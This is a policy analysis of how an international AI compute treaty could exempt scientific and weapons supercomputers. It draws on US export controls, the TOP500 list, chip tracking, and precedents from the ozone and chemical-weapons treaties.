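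El Capitan, at Livermore, runs these simulations for all three laboratories, and its work is classified. Before it moved to a classified network, scientists used it for some open research, including a tsunami-warning calculation that won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize. The system's unclassified work now runs on a separate machine, Tuolumne, which has about 4,600 of the same MI300A chips, a tenth as many as El Capitan. At 35 percent of its peak speed, even Tuolumne could train a model past the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a week.

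El Capitan, a US weapons computer, accounts for 45,000 of the 160,000 H100-equivalents in the six machines counted earlier, or 28 percent. If a cap reserved chips only for civilian science, the other five machines would need about 23,000 H100-equivalents a year instead of 32,000. But the United States is unlikely to sign a treaty that lets El Capitan wear out, so negotiators would have to find the other 9,000 a year elsewhere.

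Ownership doesn't settle what a machine is for either. The Department of Energy owns El Capitan, but it also owns Frontier and Aurora, which do mostly open research. France stopped nuclear testing in 1996 and also turned to simulation. Its atomic energy commission runs the weapons computers, and the same commission will operate Alice Recoque, a civilian EuroHPC machine.

### How Chinese centres came to be on the Entity List

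The Entity List is an American register of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, maintains it. A committee of officials from several departments can add an organisation by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote. To add an organisation, the committee must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it threatens American security or foreign policy interests.

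In February 2015 the committee added four Chinese bodies to the Entity List: the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which is a military university, and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. NUDT had used American processors and circuit boards to build two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) describes both as "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". It gives no evidence, though some may be secret. The bureau says that decisions to remove organisations draw on classified information, and decisions to add them presumably do too. Officials would still consider licence applications for the four bodies case by case.

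The 2019 listings came with more specific reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) names NUDT, the computer maker Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology as the three leaders of China's effort to build exascale machines. Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers, and the Jiangnan Institute belonged to a research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff. The committee listed both, along with three chip companies in which Sugon had a direct or indirect stake. It said the chip companies posed a significant risk of military work but did not accuse them of doing any.

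The bureau also found that NUDT had kept buying American goods under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, using four addresses not on the list. The name did little to hide the buyer, since "guofang keji" is Chinese for "defence technology". By then officials had a policy of presuming denial for any NUDT licence application, and they applied it to the new names too.

In April 2021 the committee added four more centres, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three chip designers, including Phytium. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) lists all seven for the same reason, buying American goods for activities that supported China's military, its military modernisation "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction programmes. It doesn't specify which centre did what. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said that supercomputers were vital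 to nearly all modern weapons, and mentioned nuclear and hypersonic ones (Converge Digest's *U.S. adds seven Chinese supercomputing sites to Entity List* (2021)). Her statement is a good reason to worry about any large computer, but it isn't evidence about these four centres.

More recent additions have had less to do with scientific centres. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security listed companies for helping China develop advanced computing chips, which it linked to weapons and surveillance. In November 2026 it added the data-centre company Megaspeed and six affiliates over fears they were diverting AI chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

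### What else do the listed centres do?

All these centres do civilian science, and some of it is very good. The table gives examples from four of them.

| Centre | Listed | Machine | Civilian work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin | 2015 | Tianhe-1A | Processing seismic surveys for oil exploration |
| Guangzhou | 2015 | Tianhe-2 | Simulating how neutrinos affect the growth of galaxies |
| Wuxi | 2021 | Sunway TaihuLight | Atmosphere and earthquake simulations that won Gordon Bell Prizes in 2016 and 2017 |
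| Shenzhen | 2021 | LineShine | Climate, earthquake and brain simulations, and drug screening |

The Guangzhou centre is on a university campus, and one address listed for the Zhengzhou centre is a room in a university's drug research institute. Dongarra reports that a team using LineShine screened 10 trillion possible drug compounds in under 23 hours. Such work does not disprove the American accusation, because a centre can rent the same machine to both biologists and weapons designers.

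Some projects are hard to classify as civilian or military. LineShine's users have simulated turbulence close to a wall and airflow around a whole aircraft. Designers of both airliners and missiles need these kinds of calculations.

Chinese officials have generally replied that the United States uses national security as an excuse to hold back Chinese technology. When Washington restricted remote access to AI chips in November 2026, China's foreign ministry accused it of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised "necessary measures", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

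### A rule that ignores the purpose

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) extended export restrictions to goods for supercomputers in China, without requiring proof of military use. Exporters need a licence to supply chips or computers that they know will help to build, run or repair a supercomputer there. The rule applies whoever owns the machine, so a Chinese weather centre faces the same restriction as a weapons laboratory. It now also covers Macau and every country under an American arms embargo.

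The rule defines a supercomputer as a machine with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaFLOP/s in double precision, or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. That volume is about 1,180 cubic metres, or a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. About 1,500 H100s would reach the double-precision threshold, nearly a hundred times the 16 at which the MIRI draft's controls begin. Four of LineShine's roughly 90 cabinets would exceed that threshold.

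The bureau may have had TaihuLight in mind when it chose these numbers. According to Dongarra, the machine has a peak of 125 petaFLOP/s and covers 605 square metres, so it would fill almost exactly the permitted volume if it were just under two metres tall.

The rule is hard to enforce because a chipmaker can see how many chips a customer orders but not how the customer will arrange them. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argued that officials were failing to enforce it against Chinese AI companies. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip slow enough at training to escape most other export controls. The institute calculated that about 2,700 H20s make a supercomputer, so the three companies would have had to divide their chips among roughly 500 separate clusters to stay within the rule, which no company would do unless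 it was trying to comply.

The institute also had some evidence of past violations. Tencent's instructions for one of its language models mentioned H20s, and training that model on fewer than 2,700 of them would have taken four to nine months. DeepSeek trained a model of similar size in under two months. This evidence is only suggestive, because the instructions covered just the last stage of training and Tencent had not disclosed how long the whole run took.

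The figure of 2,700 is also open to dispute. It is based on the H20's speed in TF32, an Nvidia format that keeps fewer digits than ordinary 32-bit numbers. At the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed, the threshold would be about 4,500 chips. The companies would still have needed nearly 300 clusters, so the main argument holds.

Soon after the institute published its analysis, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it that the H20 exports broke the supercomputer rule. The government could therefore enforce the rule when it chose to, but about a million H20s had already reached China.

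The rule was still in force in July 2026, according to the eCFR's *Control Policy*, the government's online text of the regulations. When the US government set terms in January 2026 for selling some advanced chips to China, it required each sale to comply with the existing controls on users and uses as well (Federal Register (2026)). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that officials moved a related requirement to another part of the regulations in January 2025 and suspended enforcement of parts of the new framework that May. These changes left exporters unsure whether the older requirement still applied until the bureau confirmed that it did.

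### What did the restrictions delay, and what did they encourage?

The clearest delay was to Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2015. Its owners planned to upgrade it with Intel's next accelerators, but the United States refused Intel an export licence. China's National University of Defense Technology designed its own accelerator instead, and the upgraded machine appeared on the TOP500 in 2018, about three years later than planned.

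But China was already making supercomputer processors before the first of these listings, and the Jinan centre had a machine that used them in 2011. TaihuLight took first place in June 2016 with Chinese processors, whose designers must have started work well before February 2015. The listings gave China another reason to continue a programme it had begun on its own initiative.

The Shenzhen centre is better evidence that the restrictions changed what China built. In 2010 it had the second-fastest machine in the world, which Sugon had assembled from Intel and Nvidia chips. The United States listed the centre in 2021 and restricted supercomputer parts for all of China in 2022. Work on LineShine's hardware began in 2023. Mint's *Built without Nvidia chips, China's LineShine supercomputer just dethroned America's most powerful* reports that the centre calls LineShine a historic leap in "overcoming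 foreign technology restrictions". The centre has an obvious interest in describing LineShine that way, but it did change suppliers.

LineShine is closely linked to listed bodies. TOP500 names the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center as its builder, and the 2021 listing includes that name as an alias of the Shenzhen centre. Its chief designer, Lu Yutong, directs both that centre and the one in Guangzhou, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking*. The Shenzhen centre is probably still listed, since removing it would take a unanimous vote. NUDT was still listed in April 2026, according to *National University of Defense Technology (NUDT)*, a profile compiled from official records.

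It is less clear how independent China has become, because nobody has disclosed who made LineShine's processors or by what process. If the factory used imported equipment, China may still depend on suppliers that the United States can influence.

In *China takes supercomputer crown from US for first time since 2017*, Clark quotes Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, who calls ordinary processors a "loophole" in American controls and wants tighter rules on exporting and manufacturing them for China. Exports can't be the main gap at the Shenzhen centre, which is listed and so already needs a licence for any American processor. The main gap could be in manufacturing, if foreign factories are making chips to Chinese designs.

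The restrictions were originally justified as a way to limit weapons simulation, but they have limited AI more. Weapons codes typically need double precision, and China's LineShine leads the world on the double-precision benchmark but is much weaker at AI training. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) reports that experts think the machine may be better evidence of China's wish for self-sufficiency than of its position in AI.

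A country also does not need the fastest computer to design a bomb. ASCI Red, the American stewardship programme's leading machine in the late 1990s, did a little over one trillion double-precision operations a second, while a single H100 can do 67 trillion. Denying China an exascale machine might have made its simulations less detailed but could not have prevented them.

### How would an agreement treat these machines?

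The United States and China would each want to classify its own machines as scientific and the other's as military. The American government defines "nuclear explosive activities" to include researching, designing, testing or maintaining a nuclear device. It listed three Chinese centres because it believed their machines did such work, and El Capitan's owners say openly that theirs does. Both countries are recognised nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty gives neither a special right to run nuclear weapons simulations. China could reasonably object if a scientific reserve supplied chips to Livermore but not to Guangzhou.

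An AI agreement could avoid that argument by leaving weapons simulation alone. It would aim to prevent dangerous AI training, and simulating a warhead does no more to advance superintelligence than simulating a hurricane. Negotiators would then only have to establish that El Capitan and LineShine were not training large models, but that would mean letting foreigners check what a weapons computer is doing. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of the MIRI draft.

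Article VII(5) of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, though they worry that this could seem unfair. A country without nuclear weapons might have to open its only large computer to full inspection while the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore faced lighter checks. The United States and China, which would lead the agreement, also have some of the most sensitive sites.

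Lighter checks would also tempt governments to cheat. A government could train a forbidden model at a weapons laboratory, or declare more of its computers sensitive. El Capitan could perform more than 10^24 FLOP in less than a day, so inspectors who saw little of its work could easily miss a training run of that size.

Negotiators could ask for concessions in return for lighter checks on military machines. The United States already keeps its open research on Tuolumne, so Livermore could accept full inspection there and request lighter checks only on El Capitan. China could divide its centres in the same way, although it would first have to admit which machines do military work. A laboratory that wanted lighter checks could also agree to use chips with little 16-bit speed, which would hamper weapons designers less than an AI company. An exascale machine with these chips could still exceed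 the limit by training in double precision, but inspectors would have more than ten times as long to notice as they would with El Capitan.

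## Does anyone know which large machines exist?

Nobody has a complete list of the world's large computers. The TOP500 is the best public record of scientific machines, but owners choose whether to appear on it, and most AI companies and many Chinese centres stay off it. Epoch AI has traced most of the world's AI chips to an owner, but far fewer to a building. The MIRI draft would make governments register every cluster bigger than 16 H100s, and no existing record is nearly that complete.

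### How a machine gets onto the TOP500

Hans Meuer, a German computer scientist, began publishing yearly counts of supercomputers by manufacturer in 1986. These counts became less useful as the gap between the fastest and slowest models widened. So in 1993 he and his colleagues started ranking individual machines by their speed on one benchmark, according to TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives*. A new list has come out every June and November since.

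Owners and manufacturers submit machines voluntarily. TOP500 asks for the maker, model, site, location, year, field of use, number of processors and memory, and Jack Dongarra collects the HPL results. Solving n equations takes about ⅔n³ operations, and LineShine's run had 37.6 million equations:

⅔ × (3.76 × 10^7)³ ≈ 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP

At its reported speed of 2.198 exaFLOP/s, that is about four and a half hours of work.

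The organisers of the TOP500 list check entries lightly. They compare sources and, for a random sample of machines, ask whoever supplied the information to put them in touch with the site. Some speeds are estimates. TOP500 says that if the organisers don't receive data for a model, they use the result of the next smaller measured system. They concede that "errors are bound to exist".

These checks would not satisfy a treaty inspector, but the list has used the same kind of test for 33 years, and anyone can download the data. LineShine is about 18 million times as fast as the leader in late 1993, Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel, which did 124 billion operations a second. Owners submit machines they want people to know about, so the list is good evidence that the machines on it exist but poor evidence that there are no others.

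### Which machines are missing?

China had 227 machines on the November 2019 TOP500 list, by CDRinfo's count, and only 30 in June 2026, according to Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). TechSpot (2026) reports that Beijing stopped submitting its most capable systems as relations with the United States worsened, and that Chinese institutions had been largely absent since 2023. China was still known to have several exascale-class systems after it stopped taking part, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025).

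LineShine first appeared on the list in June 2026, in first place. It draws 42 megawatts, more than any other machine in the top ten whose power use is public. Its entry gives the year as 2025, so it may have been running for months before it was listed.

China's return to the list was only partial. TOP500 (2026) reports that no other big Chinese system joined in November, and ServerNews (2026) describes one smaller newcomer, a China Telecom cloud system with Chinese accelerators. If insideHPC was right about several Chinese exascale machines, some of them are still missing from the list.

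The National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois also boycotts the list, according to The Next Platform, so the problem is not limited to China.

AI data centres are a much larger gap in the list. By ITPro's figures, the two biggest sites that Epoch AI tracks, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, have two to four times the capacity estimated earlier for all 500 listed machines combined. Neither site was among the 39 fastest machines in June, though each is big enough. AI companies have little reason to submit results, since they would have to stop other work for hours to get a double-precision score that few of their customers need. Some smaller AI cloud companies do submit, including Nebius in Amsterdam and Yotta in Mumbai.

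Small clusters are too slow to get on the TOP500 list. The machine in 500th place in November scored 2.86 petaFLOP/s. Microsoft's Eagle, which uses H100s, provides a way to estimate how many chips that takes. Each of its servers has 96 processor cores and eight H100s with 132 units each, which the TOP500 counts as 1,152 cores. Eagle's 2,073,600 cores therefore make exactly 1,800 servers, or 14,400 H100s, and each chip contributes about 39 trillion FLOP/s to the score. At that rate, a cluster would need about 73 H100s to enter the list. A university with 50 would be at about three times the MIRI threshold but still too small to be listed.

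### Why double precision misranks AI machines

An HPL ranking is a poor guide to training capacity, as two Japanese machines show. Fugaku has no GPUs, while CHIE-4, which belongs to the telecoms company SoftBank, has about 4,090 Nvidia B200 GPUs by the same method of counting.

| | Fugaku | CHIE-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank, June 2026 | 9 | 21 |
| HPL (petaFLOP/s) | 442 | 135 |
| 16-bit peak (exaFLOP/s) | 2.1 | 9.2 |
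| H100-equivalents | 2,100 | 9,300 |

Fugaku is more than three times as fast as CHIE-4 on HPL, but CHIE-4 has over four times Fugaku's 16-bit speed. According to TOP500, CHIE-4's score on the mixed-precision benchmark is 24.4 times its HPL score, the largest gain of any machine. At 35 percent of its peak, CHIE-4 could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under four days.

The mismatch will grow as chipmakers remove double-precision circuits. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires 64-bit arithmetic throughout, and the submission rules exclude emulation with integers, so a B300 would have to run HPL on its native 64-bit circuits, at about 1.1 trillion operations a second. Reaching 500th place would take about 2,600 B300s, which are equivalent to about 6,600 H100s. A cluster with well over half the AI computing capacity of Alps could therefore be too slow for the list.

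### One machine or several?

An entry on the list does not always correspond to one machine. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile the list, give SoftBank's CHIE-2 and CHIE-3 separate entries. The two entries have the same server model, number of cores and peak speed, and link to the same press release. Their HPL scores differ slightly, so they are probably twin clusters, but the list does not record whether a network connects them. If a network connected both of them to CHIE-4, the three would form one cluster of about 13,400 H100-equivalents.

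Related machines can also be listed under different site names. The entries for two machines in Buffalo give the web address of the same company, Core42, but one names the site "Core42" and the other "Maximus", so someone counting owners by site name would count two.

Other entries cover only part of a system. JUPITER Booster, MareNostrum 5 ACC and Shaheen III - GPU are each the accelerated section of a larger installation. Alps's entry implies 10,400 GH200s, although the machine has 10,752. The other 352, which may have been busy, broken or not yet installed when CSCS ran the test, would be enough for 22 clusters at the MIRI threshold.

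The 39 fastest machines all have named owners, but some owners disclose very little. Eagle's entry, for example, lists its country but not its town or power use.

### Counting chips instead of machines

Epoch AI tracks chips and buildings rather than relying on voluntary entries. It finds candidate sites in public sources and earlier research, then confirms their details from permits, company documents and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite its ownership figures, which link 78 percent of AI chips to a named company. But Epoch had placed only 15 percent of the chips in identified buildings. By its own estimate, the 96 sites it tracked in November hold about 45 percent of the world's capacity. The located share has therefore probably risen, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

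The ownership figure offers limited reassurance, because an inspector who knows that a company owns a million chips still has to find them. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, which leaves room for hidden facilities.

Small sites are the hardest to find. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to detect data centres reliably above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but possibly not below that. Many important scientific machines draw less than that. Alps, where the Swiss team trained Apertus, draws 7.1 megawatts on the benchmark. Of the 39 fastest machines in June, 24 had published power figures, and only seven of those drew more than 10 megawatts. The building that houses a machine may draw more, since it also needs power for cooling and may contain other computers. Small facilities also employ fewer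 people and produce fewer documents.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider only AI accelerators and leave CPUs for later research. A search with the same limit could overlook LineShine.

New chips may be easier to account for than existing ones. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. That search would be especially important, because any cluster it missed could stay outside the agreement for as long as its chips lasted.

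### What the MIRI register would add

Article V(5) of the MIRI draft would require each government to register the AI chips in its covered clusters and update the register at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues want five facts about the chips, and the TOP500 publishes some of those facts.

| Register field | In a TOP500 entry | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Site name, country and usually a town | The building |
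| Type | Processor and usually accelerator model | The accelerator in some entries |
| Quantity | Total number of cores | Number of chips |
| Serial numbers | None | All of them |
| Interconnects | Name of the machine's internal network | Links to other machines |

The missing quantity is fairly easy to work out if the listed type is right. But the June entry for a machine at Kakao, a South Korean internet company, lists an Intel Xeon processor and no accelerator. Reaching the machine's score of 69 petaFLOP/s would take more than 11,000 of those processors at full speed, so the machine almost certainly has GPUs that the entry leaves out.

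Serial numbers let inspectors detect deception that counting chips would not reveal. Without them, a government could show inspectors the same thousand chips at two sites, or replace registered chips with others and use the originals elsewhere.

Applying the draft also requires more detail about networks than the TOP500 provides. The draft treats chips in separate places as one cluster if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on the same jobs. Many TOP500 entries list a much faster network, such as 400-gigabit InfiniBand, but only for connections inside the machine. An inspector would also need to know about any cable between CHIE-2 and CHIE-3.

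The TOP500 does publish some facts that are not among those five, including measured speed and, for many machines, power use. The size of the HPL problem also gives a minimum for a machine's memory. LineShine's matrix had 37.6 million rows and columns at 8 bytes a number, or about 11 petabytes. Inspectors couldn't tell from this how much of the memory is the fast kind that AI needs, but they could use such figures to check whether a government's declaration was plausible.

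The list also comes out less often, every six months instead of every three, and owners have no duty to report an upgrade or a sale. The organisers ask people to tell them when an entry is no longer valid. A machine drops off the list when 500 others are faster, even if it is still running.

### Are public machines easier to register?

Publicly owned machines are usually easier to register because their owners already publish much about them. Of the 39 fastest machines in June, 21 were at universities or public laboratories and 18 were at companies. Twenty of the 21 public entries include power use, compared with four of the 18 company entries. At least seven company entries omit the town, compared with one public entry.

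Procurement records are another source. ECMWF's tender described every partition of its next supercomputer before it was built, and the US Department of Energy announced how many Blackwell chips Solstice would have. A treaty body could use such documents to list many machines in advance. But they only show what a buyer ordered, so someone would still have to check what arrived and record the serial numbers. The boycott in Illinois would matter little, because a public university would struggle to hide a large supercomputer.

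Publicly funded computing isn't always so well documented. Microsoft manages the Met Office's supercomputing as a service, so the contract need not identify individual chips. A university department can buy a small cluster with a research grant, and the record may be one line in its accounts.

Classified machines are a more serious exception, although some are on the TOP500. El Capitan's entry has enough detail to work out its chip count. Its predecessor at Livermore, the classified Sierra, was also listed, as was Sierra's unclassified counterpart, Lassen. The United States is not trying to hide that it owns such computers. But the TOP500 gives El Capitan's use as "Research", the same label it gives JUPITER, and confirming El Capitan's serial numbers would require giving someone physical access to the hardware.

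An intelligence agency could buy a computer from a secret budget without a public tender or a TOP500 entry. Scher and colleagues propose to find such machines through supply-chain records, electricity monitoring, whistleblowers, challenge inspections and the coalition's own intelligence agencies. Those agencies may be good at finding other countries' hidden computers but would have little reason to report their own.

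## Who could be exempted, and by what rule?

Governments could exempt scientific computing by institution, by declared use, by machine or by size of installation. They could also exempt nobody and reserve part of the capped output for science. A reserve suits a production cap best because it fixes in advance how many chips science gets, while an exemption can grow until the cap barely limits production. Someone would still have to divide the reserve. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful model for that, since it combines a ceiling for each country with approved facilities and a small allowance for ordinary laboratories.

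### Five possible rules

| Rule | Test | Who decides | What it lets through | What it wrongly blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | Is the owner or operator on an agreed list? | Governments, when they write the list | Anything a listed body does, including work for commercial tenants | Scientists at unlisted bodies or on rented cloud machines |
| Declared use | Is the stated purpose a permitted one? | A licensing office or expert panel | False declarations, and honest ones whose owners later change their plans | Research that nobody foresaw |
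| Machine | Has an inspector approved this particular computer? | A technical body | Misuse after approval | Laboratories that can't wait for approval or need a quick upgrade |
| Size | Is the installation below a set number of chips? | Whoever sets the number | Any small buyer, including AI companies that split their orders | Every large scientific machine |
| Reserve | Does the request rank high enough for a share of a fixed amount? | An allocation committee | The committee's mistakes, but never more chips than the reserve holds | Good projects that apply after the reserve has run out |

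The size rule is the easiest to administer, because a seller only has to count chips, but the number of chips it could exempt is also the easiest to underestimate. Suppose a treaty cut world output to 2.5 million H100-equivalents a year and exempted any buyer who wanted no more than 1,700. Fewer than 1,500 such buyers could together get as many chips outside the cap as the cap allowed everyone else. With a limit of 16, the same buyers would get only about 24,000.

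The cluster size that is safe to exempt can also shrink over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, about 190 H100s could do two years from now what takes 1,700 today. Their draft would ban much of the research behind this trend, which should slow the decline.

### Small orders under American export rules

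The United States came close to adopting a size rule in January 2025. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies and for small orders. Exporters would only have had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security of small orders, which the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models".

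*Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) gives the exception's limit as 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" a year for each recipient. An H100 counts as 15,824 units, so each recipient could receive 1,700 a year. The White House said that the overwhelming majority of orders were below the limit, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations "for clearly innocuous purposes". But the exception did not depend on purpose, so a start-up could have used it just as easily.

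Whether 1,700 H100s are harmless depends on what a treaty is meant to prevent. The Diffusion rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At 35 percent of their peak speed, 1,700 H100s would need over five years to perform that many, but they would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about 20 days.

Buyers could also have split their orders. Most countries outside the group of close allies had a cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents until 2027, and small orders did not count towards it. Thirty recipients could therefore have imported more than a country's allocation without using any of it, and ordered again the next year. The law firm Steptoe reports that some former officials suggested cutting the small-order limit to about 500 so that the government would see more of the shipments.

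Nobody found out how the exception would have worked, because the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, days before exporters had to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the formal repeal, on 19 November 2026, removed most of the Diffusion rule, including several licence exceptions. The only exception the firm lists as kept is for chip manufacturing, so the allowance for small orders has presumably gone.

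### The draft of March 2026

A later American draft was stricter on small buyers. According to *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could have needed a licence. An exemption would have required the exporter to monitor the chips and the buyer to accept software that prevented the chips from joining a larger cluster.

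That would have dealt with split orders directly, if the software worked. A university could presumably have linked its own chips to one another but not to another site's. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes the lowest tier a little differently, as faster approval for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. That is equivalent to about 2,500 H100s, so this tier's limit was higher than that of the Diffusion rule's exception. Owners of medium-sized installations would have had to disclose how they used the chips and let American inspectors in.

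The Commerce Department withdrew its draft rule on AI chip exports on 13 March 2026, about two weeks after sending it to other agencies, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. An official said it had never been more than a draft. Eastland (2026), in *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*, notes that the rule would have given the department's licensing office a large role in reviewing exports case by case. A scientific exemption based on declared use would need a similar office.

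The rule that took effect in November 2026 covers Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries, but its wording could help in drafting exemptions. It applies to data centres that provide such companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an owner can't stay below the threshold by dividing the chips between connected buildings. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an owner who starts providing this service after installing the chips also needs permission. An exemption for declared use would need the same provision, or a laboratory could buy chips for the declared use and later switch them to another.

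### Essential uses under the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 resembles a chip cap more closely than export controls do, because it limits how much of certain chemicals the world makes. Developed countries stopped producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for most purposes at the start of 1996, but could still make some for "essential uses".

A use qualified only if it was necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, had no feasible substitute, and could not be supplied from existing or recycled stocks. Governments nominated uses, an expert panel reviewed them, and the treaty's members approved a tonnage for each year. Asthma inhalers were the main exempted use. Once manufacturers had developed inhalers with other propellants, the exemption could shrink. The United States ended sales of the most common CFC inhaler at the end of 2008, 13 years after the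 general ban on production.

In 1994 the parties to the Montreal Protocol gave laboratories a general exemption for very pure ozone-depleting chemicals in labelled containers smaller than three litres, so laboratories did not have to apply case by case. The parties later ended the exemption for some routine tests, such as measuring oil in water, because chemists had other methods. The size limit was sensible because it would be expensive to fill refrigerators from small bottles of pure solvent. A similar limit would work less well for chips, which cost about the same per chip in small orders and can be networked afterwards.

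The treaty's exemption for methyl bromide, a pesticide, shows how large an exemption can be. When the ban took effect in developed countries in 2005, the United States got permission to use about 9,500 tonnes for "critical uses", more than a third of its 1991 consumption. American farmers had argued that the substitutes were too expensive or did not work. The amount then fell year by year, and by 2017 the country no longer requested any.

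Despite these exemptions, governments have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controls. But chemists could invent a new propellant for inhalers, and patients did not care which one they used. Scientists who train neural networks have no comparable substitute for accelerators.

ECMWF's physics forecasts would probably fail the essential-use test, since they run well on ordinary processors. The centre's learned models would have a better claim to an exemption. If a treaty had also banned frontier training, the panel might tell a laboratory to buy used chips from an AI company.

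### Research quantities of chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the production of nerve agents such as sarin but lets countries keep small amounts for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection against chemical attack. Its annex on verification sets these limits for the most dangerous group of chemicals:

| Level | Limit | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| A whole country | 1 tonne at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in any year | Annual declarations |
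| One main "small-scale facility" in each country | Within the country's tonne | Government approval, declaration and international inspection |
| One other facility for protective work | 10 kg a year | The same |
| Other facilities for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | 10 kg a year each | The same |
| Laboratories doing the same kinds of work, but not protective work | Under 100 g a year each | No declaration or inspection |

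The Convention combines nearly all the possible tests. Only certain purposes qualify, inspectors know the main facilities individually, and very small laboratories avoid the paperwork. The national ceiling limits the damage if another test fails. Every country has the same ceiling, whatever its size or wealth.

By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The treaty has also had serious failures. Syria used sarin after joining in 2013, and attackers used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. As far as is publicly known, these failures involved hidden programmes, not laboratories that exceeded their research allowance.

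The comparison is weaker on quantity. One tonne is tiny next to the 40,000 tonnes Russia once declared, and an army could do little with it. An equivalent research quantity of chips is more dangerous, because even a small share of the world's chips is enough to build machines that could exceed the MIRI training limit within days.

### Exemptions in the MIRI draft

Article IV(4) of the draft by Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body authorise "carveouts" from the training limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considered safe. A carveout could permit a supervised training run above 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Either the United States or China could veto a carveout.

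Article VIII(2) permits and encourages application-specific research that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Its examples include climate modelling, materials science and drug discovery. National representatives in a research division would interpret the boundary.

A scientist might need both provisions. The developers of another protein model the size of ESM3 could claim their research as drug discovery under Article VIII(2), but they would still need a carve-out under Article IV(4) for the training run. A neural-network climate model would usually need less computing, but above 10^22 FLOP its developers could use only techniques on an approved list. They would have to get any new method onto the list first, even for a harmless application.

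Both articles exempt activities from the limits on training and research, but not from the cap on chip production. That cap is in Article VI(7), which mentions only "modest expansion for approved applications". The draft could naturally be read as approving the same applications under all three articles, but it does not say so. A climate laboratory could therefore be allowed to train a model but unable to get the chips it needs.

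The draft also lets installations of up to 16 H100-equivalents stay outside declared facilities. Owners could not network them into something larger or move chips between sites to avoid monitoring. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to come down, for example to eight, and would leave that decision to the coalition's technical body. The rule exempts these installations only from monitoring, so their owners would still have to buy chips from the capped supply.

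### Four cases

The next table applies each rule to four kinds of owner, using the Diffusion rule's limit of 1,700 H100s for size.

| Case | Institution | Declared use | Machine | Size | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather centre | Yes, unless it rents from a cloud company | Yes | Yes | Small services yes, the largest perhaps not | Yes, probably with high priority |
| Weapons laboratory | Only if the list includes military bodies | Only if weapons simulation is a permitted use | Only if inspectors accept lighter checks | No | Only if its government gives it part of a national share |
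| University with 200 H100s | Yes | Yes, but hard to describe | Yes, but slowly | Yes | Only if someone handles small requests |
| Public machine with company tenants | Yes, tenants included | The scientific part only | Yes, with conditions on tenants | No, if it is as big as Lux | The scientific part only |

The weather centre is the easiest to exempt because its purpose is clear and few people would object. The main danger is that a badly written list of exempt centres would leave out those that rent their computing, and the US National Weather Service plans to rent.

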